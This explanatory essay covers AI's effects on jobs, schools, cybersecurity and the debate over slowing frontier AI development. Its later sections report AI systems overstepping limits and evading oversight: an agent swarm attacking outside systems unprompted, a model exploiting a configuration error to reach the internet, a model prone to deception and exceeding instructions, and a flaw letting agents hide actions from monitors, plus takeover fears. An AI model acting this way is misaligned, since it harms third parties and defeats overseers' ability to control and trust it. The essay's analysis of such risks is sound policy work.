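AI seemed likely to replace call-centre workers early, because much of their work is answering routine questions, which companies build chatbots to do. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

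A fall of 5.3% is small given what even early language models could do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour. If every call centre had made that gain while the number of calls stayed the same, the world would have needed 13% fewer agents. Either many call centres still make little use of AI, or customers are asking for more help.

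Some of the work has also moved abroad. Offshore call centres were still hiring in May 2026, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The Philippine industry association said its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, the Straits Times reported in November, though these firms also do other office work. Some companies have started hiring people again after turning to AI. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents, but it resumed hiring a year later because service had got worse.

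Young people looking for a first job may have lost more than call-centre staff have. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

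The researchers first published this finding in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, when the same calculation gave 15%. The change was hard to notice because it came from firms hiring fewer beginners, which doesn't make the news as a mass layoff does. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

The shortfall is also too small to stand out in national figures. The two most exposed groups accounted for about 57% of jobs in the age group, which makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are at most about 1.2% of the total.

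Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. This may explain an apparent contradiction with the call-centre experiment, in which beginners gained more than experts from an AI assistant that helped them answer customers but did not answer for them.

### How much of the gap AI explains

It is less certain whether AI caused the shortfall. Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The researchers calculated this first for firms with records since 2018, then for firms with records since 2021.

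| What the comparison allows for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates were a popular rival explanation, because they rose sharply in 2022 and made firms reluctant to hire. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the researchers' earlier reply to critics, argued that rates explain the general slowdown in hiring better than the losses among beginners, and the table supports that argument. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

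That could mean graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation. The evidence still warrants caution because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

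Studies of other groups have found smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 2%. However, their data end in 2024, and comparing people who already have jobs is a poor way to detect a fall in the hiring of beginners. AI is probably one cause of the American shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much of the 19% it explains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now publishes the payroll figures every month, so the next change should take much less than 33 months to find.

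The United States shows no sign of mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier (IndustryWeek, *November Jobs Report*, 2026).

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force had about 1.04 million fewer people than a year earlier, which economists put down partly to retirement and tighter immigration. If all of them were still in the country and looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6%, almost the same as in 2025. AI has also created some jobs. Construction firms added 95,000 workers in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, after both had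 cut jobs in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of this hiring to data centre construction.

### Whether retraining works

Governments usually offer retraining to workers whose jobs disappear. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. On average, training had little effect in the first year but helped more after two or three, so a government that judges a scheme after one year may close one that works.

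The best results come from programmes that train people for a particular industry with known vacancies. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) found that such programmes raised earnings by about a tenth to over a third in randomised trials. They selected their applicants carefully, so they might help less if they were open to everyone who loses a job. Several also prepared people for entry-level work in computing or finance, where AI may now be reducing openings.

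*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined American training records from 2012 to 2023. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25% less than other workers. Those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Nearly all of them trained before ChatGPT existed, so the study is better evidence that office workers can retrain than it is of which jobs will be safe. Retraining is also not an obvious remedy for a 22-year-old who has never had a job.

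### Schools banned AI, allowed it and restricted it again

Students took up AI quickly. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. The Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of British undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

Teachers noticed students using ChatGPT almost immediately, since they read what students hand in. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks within two weeks of its release, and New York City did so in January 2023. The blocks did not cover phones or home computers, where students do much of their homework.

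Schools could not safely rely on software to detect AI-written text. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 20 students in a year group of 100 had used AI, it would have caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about seven of the other 80. OpenAI withdrew it after six months. Later detectors are better, but even a low error rate is a problem because a false accusation of cheating is serious.

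Many teachers moved assessment back into the classroom. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams, had risen by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Supervised exams work however good AI models become, and they don't require AI detectors or new laws. But they are a poor test of longer work, such as a research essay.

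New York City's public schools lifted their block on ChatGPT in May 2023, after four months. The head of the school system admitted that fear had led it to overlook what AI could do for students. In March 2024, Los Angeles launched its own chatbot, Ed, to guide students through their schoolwork. The start-up that built it ran into financial trouble within about three months, and the district switched Ed off.

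In September 2026 both cities reversed course again. New York announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) questions whether districts can ban AI now that it is part of ordinary software such as search engines and word processors.

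### What AI does to learning

Little evidence supported either the earlier permissive policies or the new bans. A November 2026 Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, but only 52 (3%) could test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

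*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third group had neither. All of them then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
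|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success. The students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from a six-week after-school course in Nigeria, in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. These pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who didn't take the course, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class past about 12% of classmates. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra hours with a teacher.

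National test scores cannot settle the matter, because American scores had been falling since before the pandemic. Trials are slow. The Turkish trial tested GPT-4 in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in mid-2025, after companies had released the first reasoning models. Its main lesson probably still holds, since it depends more on whether students do their own thinking than on how capable the chatbot is. New York City could have produced useful evidence if it had introduced its AI restrictions, which apply only to younger pupils, in some schools before others.

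### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI changed computer security suddenly. The free program ARTEX uses a language model to look for weaknesses in computer systems so that security staff can repair them, but criminals can use such a program on other people's systems. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carries an alert in which the FBI says this misuse had begun by August 2026. The FBI warns that people with little technical skill can now attack several complex targets at once. Attackers also stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

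Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine such programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new.

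Japan has the best figures because companies there report leaks of personal data to a national regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives totals that readers can use to work out the daily rate.

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
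| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of attacks nearly doubled by the summer, then rose about fivefold between September and early October. *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's totals do not separate those attacks from the rest. The totals also leave out banks and telephone companies, so the real number is higher.

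Attacks may have risen less than reports of them. Many companies give their customers' data to the same outside firm, such as one that sends their marketing emails. If every affected client files a report, one successful attack can produce thousands of reports, though the harm to customers is real either way. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), an attack on one such firm on 13 November led to leaks at about 2,200 companies. A private survey counted fewer than ten breaches a month at firms of this kind until the summer, but 52 in November.

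British figures also suggest the change was abrupt. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency had reported 429 and 204 the year before. Unless it changed how it classifies incidents, serious attacks were becoming less common until just before the autumn.

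In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. She also notes that officials blamed most of the country's recent computer outages on technical faults.

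ARTEX's developer and the authorities reacted fairly quickly. The developer took the program off its public page in October, and Japan's government promised emergency measures at the end of that month. The FBI published its alert in November, about three months after the first known misuse, and the NCSC's advice followed within days. But removing ARTEX from the web did little to protect anyone, because copies still circulate, as do several similar programs.

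### Three hours to break in, 43 days to repair

According to the FBI's alert, some attackers went from choosing a target to controlling important parts of its system in under three hours. Organisations take far longer to repair known flaws. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, looking at flaws that the American government lists as already in use by attackers. The median time to install a fix everywhere it was needed rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before.

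Attackers have meanwhile started earlier. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average about a week before the fix was released. An organisation that took 43 days to install fixes would have finished before the average first attack in 2018, but would have been exposed for about 50 days in 2025. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different flaws. Most of the change came before the AI attacks of 2026.

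Faster repairs would not have stopped most of those attacks, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the programs mostly got in through leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, which can be corrected without waiting for a software company's fix. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It advises organisations to know which of their systems are reachable from the internet, close off any that don't need to be, protect accounts properly and watch for unusual activity. It also recommends planting false passwords that no honest user would try, so that an intruder who uses one sets off an alarm.

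Organisations could have done all this years ago. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes a speech in which the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blames a habit of "doing tech on the cheap". A company with weak passwords could go unnoticed for a long time when attackers had to search for victims by hand, but not when a program searches day and night at little cost.

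### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders have the same technology, and some use it well. In June 2026 an NCSC director told a conference that the British government was using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems in advance and to detect attacks. Attackers' programs are currently easy to detect because they try so many things in a short time, but future ones may be harder to detect.

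Finding software flaws improves security only once they are fixed. The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, according to The Record. Organisations that already take 43 days to make the most urgent repairs would then have many more to make. If AI finds more flaws without speeding up repairs, it could even help attackers, who can study each published fix to learn what was wrong.

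The NCSC also argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. An attacker loses almost nothing if an agent fails 99 times out of 100. A hospital that lets an agent disconnect suspicious computers could lose access to patient records during an operation if the agent is wrong once. One of the agency's technical chiefs therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, until automated defences are reliable enough to act alone. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI can benefit defenders, but only in organisations with the staff to act on what it finds.

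### Speed, incentives and missing evidence

The gap has widened most clearly in computer security, where attackers have become faster and repairs slower. This is partly because no company can replace its old systems in the few weeks it took Japan's reports to rise fivefold. But companies had years to fix weak passwords and little incentive to do so. A company that neglects security keeps all the money it saves, while its customers suffer much of the harm from a leak. The 2,200 Japanese companies whose data leaked through an outside firm could not have repaired that firm's systems.

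Schools have partly addressed cheating with AI through supervised exams, which make it much harder for students to pass off a chatbot's work as their own. They have made less progress in finding out when AI helps children learn, mainly because they lack evidence. A district can announce a ban in a day, but a good trial takes a year or more and costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other districts. This helps explain why four years of widespread use produced only 52 useful studies.

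The labour market as a whole has adjusted well so far, but the employment shortfall among young workers has kept widening. It grew by only four percentage points in the eleven months after July 2025, which was slow enough to allow a response. Governments do not know how much of the shortfall AI has caused, and employers have a reason to let it grow. Training a beginner costs money, and the beginner may later leave for a competitor. In return, firms used to get some routine work that AI can now often do. If enough firms stop hiring beginners, they will run short of experienced staff in about ten years, and current employment figures cannot show that harm.

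## Slowing AI down or speeding adaptation up

Companies can narrow the gap between AI and society's responses by building AI more slowly or releasing it in smaller steps. Societies can narrow it by making themselves harder to damage or by using AI to respond faster. Slowing down got most of the attention in 2026, but companies' self-imposed delays have probably given societies little extra time so far.

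### From a pause to "pacing"

A slowdown helps if it delays a danger while work on the response continues. Suppose a threat is 21 months away and the response takes three years. Society would be exposed for 15 months. Delaying the threat by a year would cut that to three months.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted developers to agree on shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to impose one if the labs refused. No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed a pause.

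Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause made little sense then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the risks of those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is fair for technical research but weaker for institutions, which got some extra time by accident when published progress stalled after GPT-4. During that lull, EU negotiators settled the AI Act, and Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes.

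In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request. Their letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down later, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing AI down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies,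 having companies in democracies agree on common limits, and seeking a deal with countries such as China. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well.

OpenAI had already begun to slow down. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. On 20 September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that the model was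 more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions.

On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would extend Anthropic's waiting period to 60–90 days and apply it to every frontier developer.

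### Why six weeks buys two or three days

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep using existing models to find better methods during the delay, and those methods will be ready when pretraining starts.

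The waiting periods do more because they interrupt the feedback loop. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60–90 day rule would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group's model had recently underestimated how much AI speeds up AI progress.

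Competition limits what one company can gain even from a much longer delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that reaches the second kind of AI first is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

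Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period and calls the total the cumulative hazard. Let V be the amount by which this total falls if every lab takes one month longer. Labs that each decide for themselves stop slowing down when V falls to

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives 0.0075 + 0.075, or 0.0825. A single rule for all the labs would keep slowing them until V fell to r, or 0.0025. So a month of delay has to be 33 times as useful before competing labs will accept it.

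Most of that difference comes from the prize, since a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The rest exists because each lab causes only a third of the danger but bears the whole loss from its own delay.

| Who slows down | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
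| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | – | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, at the best common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab that almost gives up capability research achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that a rule applied to all three labs would, because the other two cause two-thirds of the danger. If the first lab became perfectly safe and its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would still be 60%.

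These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The 75% starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because companies have behaved much as the model implies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

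The model also implies that slowing AI down would raise the risk if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, because people would live with dangerous but badly understood systems for longer.

### The case against slowing down

Governments refuse mainly because they fear losing to each other. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the proposal.

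This is a strong objection to a long American slowdown. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a slowdown of one or two years would use up the whole lead. He would lengthen it by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Under either plan, a slowdown lasting years would still require an agreement with China. A slowdown of a few months under a common rule within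 the United States could work without one.

Other critics object to who would be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company can check whether a training run has moved from November to January. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects to giving the decision to a regulator. He argues that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that companies with large legal teams would write its rules.

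Embedded evaluators would answer part of this, because they could see training schedules that the public can't. In a pilot review earlier this year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes. Lifland concedes that having a government decide which models to block would have many problems, but he prefers it to having companies judge their own products.

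If AI leads to cures, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the lost benefits are smaller than they first appear, because people can keep using current models while the development of new ones slows. Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use existing models, and the slow adoption of AI at work supports this.

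Some critics consider the proposals far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. He is right that slowing down so slightly does not help much if the canyon is there. But the comparison leaves out what people might learn along the way, which is the whole point of Amodei's plan.

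### Releasing AI early and in small steps

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts better to a series of small changes than to one large one. In a February 2023 essay, Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its faults and write rules while the stakes are still low. The company had tried a version of this in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases.

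Early release prompts some institutions to respond. Stack Overflow, Italy's privacy regulator and the lawmakers drafting Europe's AI Act all responded to ChatGPT within five months of its release, which they would not have done if the model had been kept secret. Early release helps less with harms that take a careful trial to detect, such as students learning less when a chatbot does their work.

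Karnofsky replied to Piper in March 2023 that rushing forward cannot make change slow enough for society to keep up. He wanted people to debate the right pace publicly, choose warning signs in advance, and commit to slowing down when those signs appeared. He also worried about governments acting just to do something, and he could not yet name a regulation he was confident in.

His objection applies more to fast development than to small steps. A company could release a model in stages and still build the next one slowly. If it builds quickly, each step is larger or comes sooner after the last, and either makes it harder to learn from one release before the next.

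Withholding models also has a drawback. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expects research to continue at its current pace but thinks companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would make misuse harder and lengthen the adaptation buffer, but the companies could use their unreleased models to speed up research while everyone else judged AI by older ones. A better compromise is to give a new model first to evaluators and people who repair software, and to publish what it can do before selling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now releases models gradually inside the company, with a safety review before a model moves from sealed research environments to staff use and another before it reaches the public.

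### Making society harder to damage

Resilience does not require anyone to agree about the speed of AI. It means repairing known weaknesses, detecting harm early and helping people recover.

While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The fix therefore took months to reach users. Governments and large companies could pay for more frequent releases of the free software they depend on, and for automatic updates in hospitals and small agencies.

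**Disease monitoring.** Early detection matters most when growth is exponential. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when about a 25th as many people are infected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many cities tested sewage for the virus, a method that shows it is spreading even if nobody goes to a doctor. Sewage testing can also detect other pathogens, whether from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone who used AI to make them.

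**Income support.** Unemployment benefits help people who lose their jobs whatever the cause, so governments can improve them without first settling how much AI is to blame. Government benefits protected many Americans during the pandemic. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, yet the poverty rate that counts those benefits fell by 2.6 percentage points that year, to 9.1%. But some states' old computer systems delayed payments by weeks. American unemployment insurance also normally requires previous earnings, so it does little for young people who cannot find a first job, the group with the clearest sign of harm from AI so far.

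Stronger public agencies make the other measures possible. An agency needs enough technical staff to understand an evaluator's report and the authority to act on it. Amodei models embedded evaluators on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Le Pogam's worry about regulators is a reason to set clear procedures for them and let courts overrule them, not to weaken them, since a weak agency would depend even more on what companies choose to tell it.

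Resilience measures such as updated software and sewage tests may not stop an AI system that has escaped human control and is more capable than the people defending against it. Lifland demands a pause because of such dangers, and resilience cannot replace safer development in dealing with them. It can still reduce the damage from weaker systems and from people who misuse them, which are the threats that institutions have already faced.

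### Using AI to respond faster

AI can also help societies respond faster. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In 2023, Karnofsky described a hopeful version of the feedback loop, in which early powerful systems help people find better ways to make later ones safe and to monitor whether companies follow the rules.

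The best evidence comes from computer security. During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in free software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, and the company repaired these and resumed training 11 days after stopping. It could move that fast because it controlled the systems, employed the engineers and was losing valuable research time every day, none of which was true of the Brotli correction.

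Forecasts could help governments start adapting earlier. In 2024, language models already came close to the average accuracy of human forecasters on public prediction platforms. A government could ask a much better model thousands of questions a day about which abilities will become cheap and when. These forecasts are useful only if a warning triggers action, such as releasing money that officials have already set aside for defences.

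In public administration, reported time savings from AI have not always come with evidence of higher productivity. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's business department evaluated the same assistant and found no firm evidence that its staff became more productive. A British government tool later sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results close to those of officials. Automating this kind of work can save weeks, and newer agents can do much more of it.

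One objection is that institutions are slow for reasons other than a lack of analysis. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another of its kind. Europe's rules for general-purpose models took 11 days to draft and another 27 months to become binding, so an AI that drafted them instantly would have saved about 1% of the time.

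Some of the remaining 99% is worth keeping because it lets people who will live under a law object to it. But officials also spend time waiting for inspectors, technical standards and answers to routine applications, and AI can shorten those waits if agencies are allowed to change their procedures. The gains will be largest where one organisation can both find a problem and fix it, and much smaller where a parliament has to settle a conflict of interests.

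### What is worth doing at any speed

Many of these measures would be worth taking even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Criminals already exploit default passwords and old software, natural epidemics will come regardless of AI, and people lose jobs in ordinary recessions. Better benefit systems and well-staffed agencies are useful in all these cases. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan call for "low-regret" policies, which have little downside if fears about automated AI research prove exaggerated. They count preparing for pacing among these policies, though not necessarily pacing itself. Methods for checking what AI systems a company or country is training take years to develop, so governments would need to start developing them before knowing whether they will use them.

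A waiting period has a similar advantage because it slows progress least when AI is improving slowly. If a company produces a much better model once a year, a 75-day wait adds at most about a fifth to each cycle. If it produces one every two months, the same wait could more than double the cycle. Researchers can keep working with older models during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller in both cases. A pause of several years could prevent a disaster if AI is close to escaping control and researchers use the time well, but it would sacrifice years of benefits if progress was about to slow anyway.
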